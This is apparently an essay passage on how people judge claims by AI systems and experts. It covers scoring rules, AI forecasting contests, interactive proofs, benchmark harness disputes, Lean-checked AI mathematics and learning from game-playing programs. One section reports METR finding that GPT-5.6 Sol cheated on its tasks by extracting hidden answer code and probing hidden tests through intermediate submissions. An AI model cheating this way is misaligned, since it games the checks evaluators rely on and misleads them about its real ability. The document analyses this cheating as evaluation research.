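The first forecaster does better by committing herself to probabilities that turned out to be nearer the truth. But the rule doesn't reward people for sounding more certain than they are. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states the probability q, she expects a score of

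p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and she minimizes the term before it by setting q equal to p. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the judge averaged the distances between forecasts and outcomes without squaring them, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1. Lower scores are better under this rule, so she would gain by exaggerating. A developer who trained a machine to minimise that score would teach it to exaggerate too.

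Even proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. The *logarithmic score* adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, and another gave both 0.3. The first has the better Brier score (0.45 against 0.49, where lower is better), but the second has the better logarithmic score (−2.4 against −3.0, where closer to zero is better). A judge should therefore choose the rule before seeing the forecasts.

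Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to 0 by forecasting that the Sun will rise, so a judge has to compare forecasters on the same events.

Luck has a large effect when there are few questions. Suppose each of a series of independent events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 0.7 every time, and a slightly overconfident one says 0.8. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever more than three quarters of the events happen. With three questions, all three have to happen, and the probability of that is 0.7³, or about 34%. With 50 questions, the overconfident forecaster still scores better about 22% of the time, and with 200, about 5%.

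### AI forecasters against people

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI forecasters with people. The AI entrants, or *bots*, are programs that use language models to research a question and produce a probability. A team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, on the same questions. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

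*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for each tournament. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
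| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots had nearly closed the gap by spring 2026, when the two teams answered the same 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the Pros or slightly better. Metaculus warns that this does not show the teams were equal. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, according to Wilson, four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring.

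AI did even better in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. But with so many entrants, the winner is probably lucky as well as skilful. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results, even though its author works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters.

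One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The record is impressive, but people heard about it because he won, so a judge would also need to know how many people with similar programs lost their money.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, measures AI systems against *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. On questions taken from forecasting platforms and betting markets, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The Institute had last collected superforecasters'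 predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI predictions on later questions. It acknowledged that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 study had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the complaint is fair. Comparing a machine with people who can't use their usual methods biases the result in the machine's favour, just as withholding examples from language models biased the grammar tests against them.

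Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. The Institute had earlier found a nearly perfect correlation (0.994) between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. A system that repeats a good market price will get a good Brier score, but it is like the guru's follower, because its forecast adds no information for someone who already knows the price.

The better test is whether a forecaster can beat the market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, calculated that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had clearly done so by August, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no advantage would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by luck. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, so the result doesn't show that people have a skill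 the machines lack.

Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. They are weaker evidence about other questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, and it gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score this answer until 2040, and even then one outcome will be little evidence of whether 7% was a sensible figure.

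Governments and companies often want conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. If the city doesn't cut the budget, nobody can score the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still thought the systems were worse at these questions than top superforecasters. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore only weak evidence that an AI system can answer conditional ones well.

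### Interactive proofs

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak judge can sometimes check a claim made by a much stronger reasoner, even one the judge has no reason to trust. They called the method an *interactive proof*. The judge asks the stronger reasoner, known as the *prover*, random questions that a prover making a false claim would probably get wrong. Goldman's novice, by contrast, judges the experts and leaves the disputed question to them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes assessing the issue for yourself as extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of their training.

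The standard example uses *graphs*, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point. But they aren't isomorphic, because you can follow the lines from any point to any other only in the ring. People can see this at once with six points. With thousands of points, it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, and nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast for every pair.

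Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic. The judge can test the claim like this:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The judge renames the points of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether it came from A or B.
4. The judge compares this answer with the coin toss.

If A and B aren't isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

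The judge only has to toss coins, rename points and compare answers. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't depend on how the prover works or whether it is honest. In this respect, the test is stronger than a track record, because a forecaster with an excellent record could still lie about the next question. But the coin tosses must stay secret, because a prover that saw them could pass every round without knowing anything about the graphs.

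In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed how far this method can go. He proved that two classes of problems, *IP* and *PSPACE*, are the same. *IP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a judge of a "yes" answer through a reasonably short exchange, with only a small chance that a false claim gets through. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Since PSPACE includes problems that no known method can solve quickly, a judge can check answers that would take far too long to find.

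The main trick is to turn a claim into a claim about a sum. For example, the values of f(x, y) = x + y + xy for the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. A judge who doesn't want to do the addition can ask a prover for the total and for a formula for how much of it comes from each value of x. An honest prover answers "5" and "3x + 1", and the judge checks that the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 4, add up to 5.

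A prover who falsely claimed a total of 6 would need a different formula, such as 2x + 2. The judge picks a random value of x, such as 7, and calculates f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 7 + 15 = 22. The correct formula also gives 22, but the false one gives 16. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the judge picks x at random from a million values, the chance of missing a false formula is at most one in a million.

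A judge can easily add four numbers without help, but 100 variables would give 2¹⁰⁰ cases to add up. With help, the judge can deal with one variable at a time and needs to calculate f only once, at the end. Shamir extended this approach to problems structured like a game, where the question is whether one player has a good reply to every move the other might make.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the theorem with an alien that plays chess. If the alien beat every human player, people would know only that it played better than they did. IP = PSPACE implies that it could also prove that it had a winning strategy, without going through every possible game. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about chess on boards of any size with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, because ordinary chess is a single finite problem. The conversation would convince people that the alien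 could force a win but wouldn't teach them how.

The prover also has to be strong enough to answer the questions. In Shamir's method an honest prover may have to do an enormous calculation, and no existing machine could do it for chess.

The judge and the prover have to share an exact statement of the problem, even if they don't think alike. They must mean the same two graphs and the same rules of chess, and the judge has to trust arithmetic and the coin. Programs that check formal proofs line by line also need an exact statement. A claim such as "this drug is safe" isn't exact enough until someone specifies which harms count, how often they may occur and in which patients. People who disagree about those choices will disagree about what the machine has proved.

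### When the result depends on the scoring rule

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this kind of disagreement in June 2026. It uses software tasks of different lengths to measure a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, not how long the model can keep working.

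OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would decide whether it had succeeded. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

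| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the judge leaves out the attempts with cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Leaving out those attempts also reduces the evidence, and METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

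METR's usual rule seems right for someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, but that skill won't help a customer who asks for a new program, because there will be no hidden answer. The rule may still underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. Someone worried about security has good reason to count the cheating as an ability in itself.

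The cheating also made the outside check less reliable, because a reasoner that can read a hidden test can produce whatever the test accepts. Goldman's example of an eclipse prediction doesn't have this weakness, because the astronomer can't influence whether the eclipse happens.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

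A similar dispute about ARC-AGI-3 involved no cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's new model with two *harnesses*, another name for the scaffolds that connect a model to its task. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each answer.

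| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It objected that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise its history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its published comparison changed only how the model's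 memory worked.

ARC Prize replied that the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same simple conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move. With that harness and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But the Standard harness is better for testing whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering.

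Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Judges who disagree about the rule can therefore still agree on what each model scored under each rule, and they can check whether the order of two models stays the same when the rule changes. Astra beat Sol with the Standard harness. It was also far ahead when both models could keep their reasoning, although Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's own version of the test and a different set of games. Judges can conclude that Astra is better at these games whichever harness they prefer, even if they disagree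 about how much better.

For time horizons, the order depends on how METR scores Sol's cheating. METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol's estimate is below that if its cheating counts as failure, but far above it if the cheating counts as success. METR could still report that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. But to find out which model is better at long tasks, it would need more tests whose answers a model can't reach. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more.

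## Machine proofs and human understanding

The judge in an interactive proof can become almost certain that a claim is true without learning why. Mathematicians now face something similar when an AI system writes a proof that nobody understands and another program confirms that every step is valid. People then know that the theorem is true, but they may disagree about whether mathematics has made progress.

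### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in an exact formal language. One of the best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone has to supply three things:

1. A definition: a number is even if it is twice some whole number.
2. A statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
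3. A proof: if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

A reader accepts the last line at once, but Lean needs a rule for every step, such as the rule for taking out the common factor 2. Lean has routines that find many small steps automatically, and a large library of theorems that people have already proved.

A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, makes the final check. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which relates mathematical statements to types in computing and proofs to programs, as The Indian Express explains. In the example, the proof is a program that takes k and m and returns k + m, together with evidence that twice this number equals a + b. The kernel accepts the program only if its output has the type the statement requires. The result of this outside check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

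Lean could still accept a bad proof if its kernel had a bug. A proof might also rest on an extra axiom, or contain the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to skip a gap. Users can find extra axioms and uses of "sorry" fairly easily by asking Lean to list everything a theorem assumes.

Checking the statement is harder. The mathematician Najib Idrissi points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the mathematics being claimed. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. If an AI system accidentally added an impossible condition to a conjecture, Lean could accept its proof for the same reason, even though the conjecture remained unproved. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. For instance, subtracting one natural number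 from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

### Two proofs that people couldn't check by hand

Long before Lean, mathematicians were arguing about proofs nobody could follow. The *four-colour theorem* says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. But if it contained any arrangement on the list, a smaller map would also need five colours, which is a contradiction. The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and the computer did much of the checking.

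The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians should be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it, and that nobody could do this for the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He concluded that anyone who accepted the proof was relying partly on an experiment with a machine and had changed what "proof" means.

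Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon. Simon gives ordinary proofs at first, but later says that some proofs are too long to include and that he has checked them himself. The other Martian mathematicians can't always prove these results themselves, but they accept them because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was the same kind of appeal to authority, though people may have good evidence that the computer is reliable.

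An AI system that finds its own proofs is more like Simon than Appel and Haken's program was, because Appel and Haken knew which cases their program was checking. Proof assistants partly answer Tymoczko's objection. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. People who accept this proof still rely on a machine, but they can trust a small kernel, which has checked many other theorems, rather than a long program written for a single purpose.

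Thomas Hales proved the *Kepler conjecture*, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. His proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. Hales therefore led a project to formalise the proof, which took about 20 years of human work and produced around 500,000 lines.

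AI has made formalising proofs much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so it didn't discover anything new about the theorem. Nobody is likely to read all 13 million lines, but a mathematician can easily check that the formal statement matches Fermat's claim.

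### When the formal proof isn't the written proof

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from referees to Lean. Readers may mistakenly think Lean has checked a written paper when it has only checked a translation of it into Lean's formal language.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example of a wrong proof of a true theorem. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the wrong proof into Lean, it silently corrected the mistake and produced a valid formal proof. Lean's approval therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not whether the original argument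 was valid.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI claimed that they don't, and published a paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper bounds the size of a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean result is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation.

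Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, people have good reason to believe the theorem but still have to check the paper before relying on its methods.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. Their argument applies to methods that must work for every possible text. Experts can still compare a single paper with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

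### A disproof that people could follow

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points that form two equilateral triangles with one-unit sides and a shared side give five.

For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away, including the one 3 units across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns each of these distances into 1. With bigger grids and better choices of distance, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows slightly faster than the number of points, n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, every large enough set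 has fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

The model found sets that break this limit for some fixed ε. A mathematician can generalise Erdős's grid by treating its points as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and then replacing these numbers with a richer system called a *number field*. The model used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number fields. Will Sawin explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that the obvious approach, taking more and more points from one field, only recovers Erdős's result, so it gives no sign that other fields might help.

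Sawin and eight other mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter, simpler version, which needs only one prime number with a special property where the model had used many. In their version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of points, n, would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^(1+ε) was twice as large as n. The result still matters because it shows that the conjecture is false.

Each of the nine also wrote a comment. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but it didn't provide the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

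Timothy Gowers suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving experts a series of hints, written as k bits of information (k zeros and ones), after which they need time t to work out the proof. They could also try every possible hint, so he proposed a difficulty of roughly

2ᵏ + t

Ten bits of hints can distinguish among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, and twenty among about a million. In this case, "look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, though a valuable one because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guessed that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem. Because the measure depends on what experts already know, it is useful for comparing a machine with those experts, but not for judging how hard the proof was for the machine.

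Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group of experts like the one that studied the model's solution would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it. But nobody had a reason to bring such a group together. She also warned that one success doesn't show how often AI systems wrongly claim to have proofs.

### What people did with the idea

Mathematicians soon used the same idea on another problem, which is good evidence that they had understood it. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding any two of them, or one to itself, gives 7 different sums, and multiplying them in the same way gives 9 different products. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 10 sums but only 7 products. According to the *sum-product conjecture*, at least one of the two counts must be close to n² for any large set of n numbers.

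In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) built counterexamples using number fields of increasing complexity. Each is a set of n numbers with fewer than n^(2−c) sums and fewer than n^(2−c) products, where c is a tiny fixed number. They say the unit distance result inspired them to try, but that nearly all the ideas in the proof were their own. GPT-5.5 Pro helped them test early ideas and suggested an easier proof of one step. The original conjecture about whole numbers could still be true.

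*The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, October 2026) proves that this kind of construction can't produce a counterexample within any single number field. Mathematicians therefore know that the increasing complexity of the fields is essential to the disproof, which the disproof alone didn't show. This fits Dellsén's account of understanding as grasping what a result depends on.

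### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large releases gave people much more to understand. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised every argument. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from a model that wasn't publicly available.

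| Status of the October release | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts published on 6 October | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised | 14 |
| Main results formalised in Lean, out of the remaining 719 | 300 (about 42%) |

The withdrawals came from one mistake with a plus or minus sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the revisions concerned proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

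OpenAI had called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most to be correct or fixable but some to have serious mistakes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The small number of withdrawals is only weak evidence that the rest are correct, because people can't withdraw a manuscript for a mistake nobody has found. In November, mathematicians were still working through the release.

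Other experts complained about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that one of her colleagues couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at gave better credit to earlier work.

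Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out the model's success rate. Solving 372 problems out of 1,000 would suggest a different level of ability from solving 372 out of 10,000, even if every proof were correct. A company could also appear to make progress by attempting more problems with the same model.

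Later that month OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics, "exists" in the sense that mathematicians require. It gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before anyone published it. Until it is published, mathematicians are in the position of Simon's colleagues.

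### Counting solutions or understanding them

William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He denied that they were trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Ng's *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026) quotes Thurston as saying that the dispute over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. People knew that four colours were enough, but still wanted to understand why.

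Terence Tao makes a similar argument about AI in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave that summer. For a long time, he says, mathematicians could treat solved problems as a sign of progress towards their other goals. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique along the way and taught it to students, who found other uses for it. A machine can solve the problem without any of this happening. Tao cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

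He then sets out what mathematicians want from a solution. They want someone to find it, someone to verify it, and a clear explanation that other mathematicians can absorb and use. They also want it to become part of the standard theory in textbooks, usually in a better form than the original. AI has sped up finding and verifying far more than the other steps, so Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them.

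Better AI writing may not completely solve this. Tao notes that people writing up a proof often take special care over the parts they found hard, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written proofs can make easy and difficult steps look equally easy, which makes them pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, Tao said that blindly pursuing more solutions is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to the Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't the destination. If a machine solves a problem too quickly, people may never try the approaches that would have taught them something else.

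The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Gowers's related worry that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, so the mathematical literature could grow enormously with no community left that understands it. That would make each new proof harder to understand, even if the machines' explanations didn't get any worse.

Other mathematicians give more weight to the solutions themselves. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the October release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Idrissi, who largely agrees with Thurston and Tao, also thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains nothing. OpenAI announced in October that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind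 of problem. If the disproof is correct, programmers have a reason to look for faster methods they had thought impossible, even if they don't understand the proof.

Counting solutions can also fairly measure what machines can do, if the count includes failures. Tao describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable solution. This is better evidence of ability than a company's list of successes, because the organisers chose the problems and reported the three that no system solved. But the result doesn't show whether anyone learned anything from the solutions.

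I think a certified theorem that nobody understands is progress in knowledge but not in understanding. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, Lean's check gives them good reason to believe the theorem, and they can use it in other proofs. They don't yet know why it is true or whether the same idea would work elsewhere. Mathematicians learned both from the unit distance proof.

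Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes formal proof, points out in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that people also write proofs that no one fully understands. A paper may have 20 authors who each understand only one part. A reader who gets stuck can still ask the author of that part, but if nobody understands any part of a machine's proof, there may be no one to ask.

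### Teaching chess grandmasters

If a machine has learned something that people can understand, people should be able to learn it from the machine and then do better on new problems. This test of *teachability* is harder to pass than a test of whether an explanation sounds convincing, because people have to use what they have learned.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. They wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have and teach them to grandmasters.

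When AlphaZero analyses a position, its neural network turns each board into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers for the moves AlphaZero preferred with those for weaker alternatives. They treated a *concept* as a list of weights that gives the preferred line a higher score. If z⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred line, z⁻ the list for the weaker one and v the list of weights, then v must satisfy

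v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If the preferred line gives (3, 1) and the weaker one gives (1, 2), the weights (1, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, so they pick out the preferred line. Many other weights would also work, so the method searches for ones that use as few of the network's numbers as possible.

Many of these concepts would be useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

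- **Novelty.** They found the main patterns in the network's numbers for AlphaZero's own games and for games between strong human players. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's patterns could reproduce it better than the human ones could.
- **Teachability.** They chose positions that showed the concept clearly and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept if this student then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions more often than a student trained on other positions did.

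Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions based on the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher than at the start, though some improved much more than others.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain this. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and each had a 40% chance of solving any puzzle, each would have about a 42% chance of solving more of the twelve puzzles after than of the twelve before. The chance of all four doing so would be only about 3% (0.42⁴).

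But no comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary puzzles instead, so some of the improvement might have come from getting used to the kind of position in AlphaZero's puzzles. The correct answers were also AlphaZero's own moves, so the puzzles measured agreement with AlphaZero. The evidence that these moves are good comes from the games AlphaZero has won against other strong programs. Without such a record, people could improve on a test like this by learning a machine's mistakes.

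### Go players after AlphaGo

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, provides evidence from many more people. In 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied how professionals' play had changed. They compared more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a strong Go program would have made.

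Human play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also started making more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier ones. The professionals therefore seem to have learned to try different ideas as well as make fewer mistakes.

This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would give, because other things also changed for professional players over those years. Some players may have memorised a program's opening moves, so a better test of understanding is how well they play after the game leaves the sequences they have studied. As with chess, a machine evaluated the moves, but Go programs have beaten the best human players, which is good evidence that its evaluations are mostly sound.

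### Progress that nobody can learn

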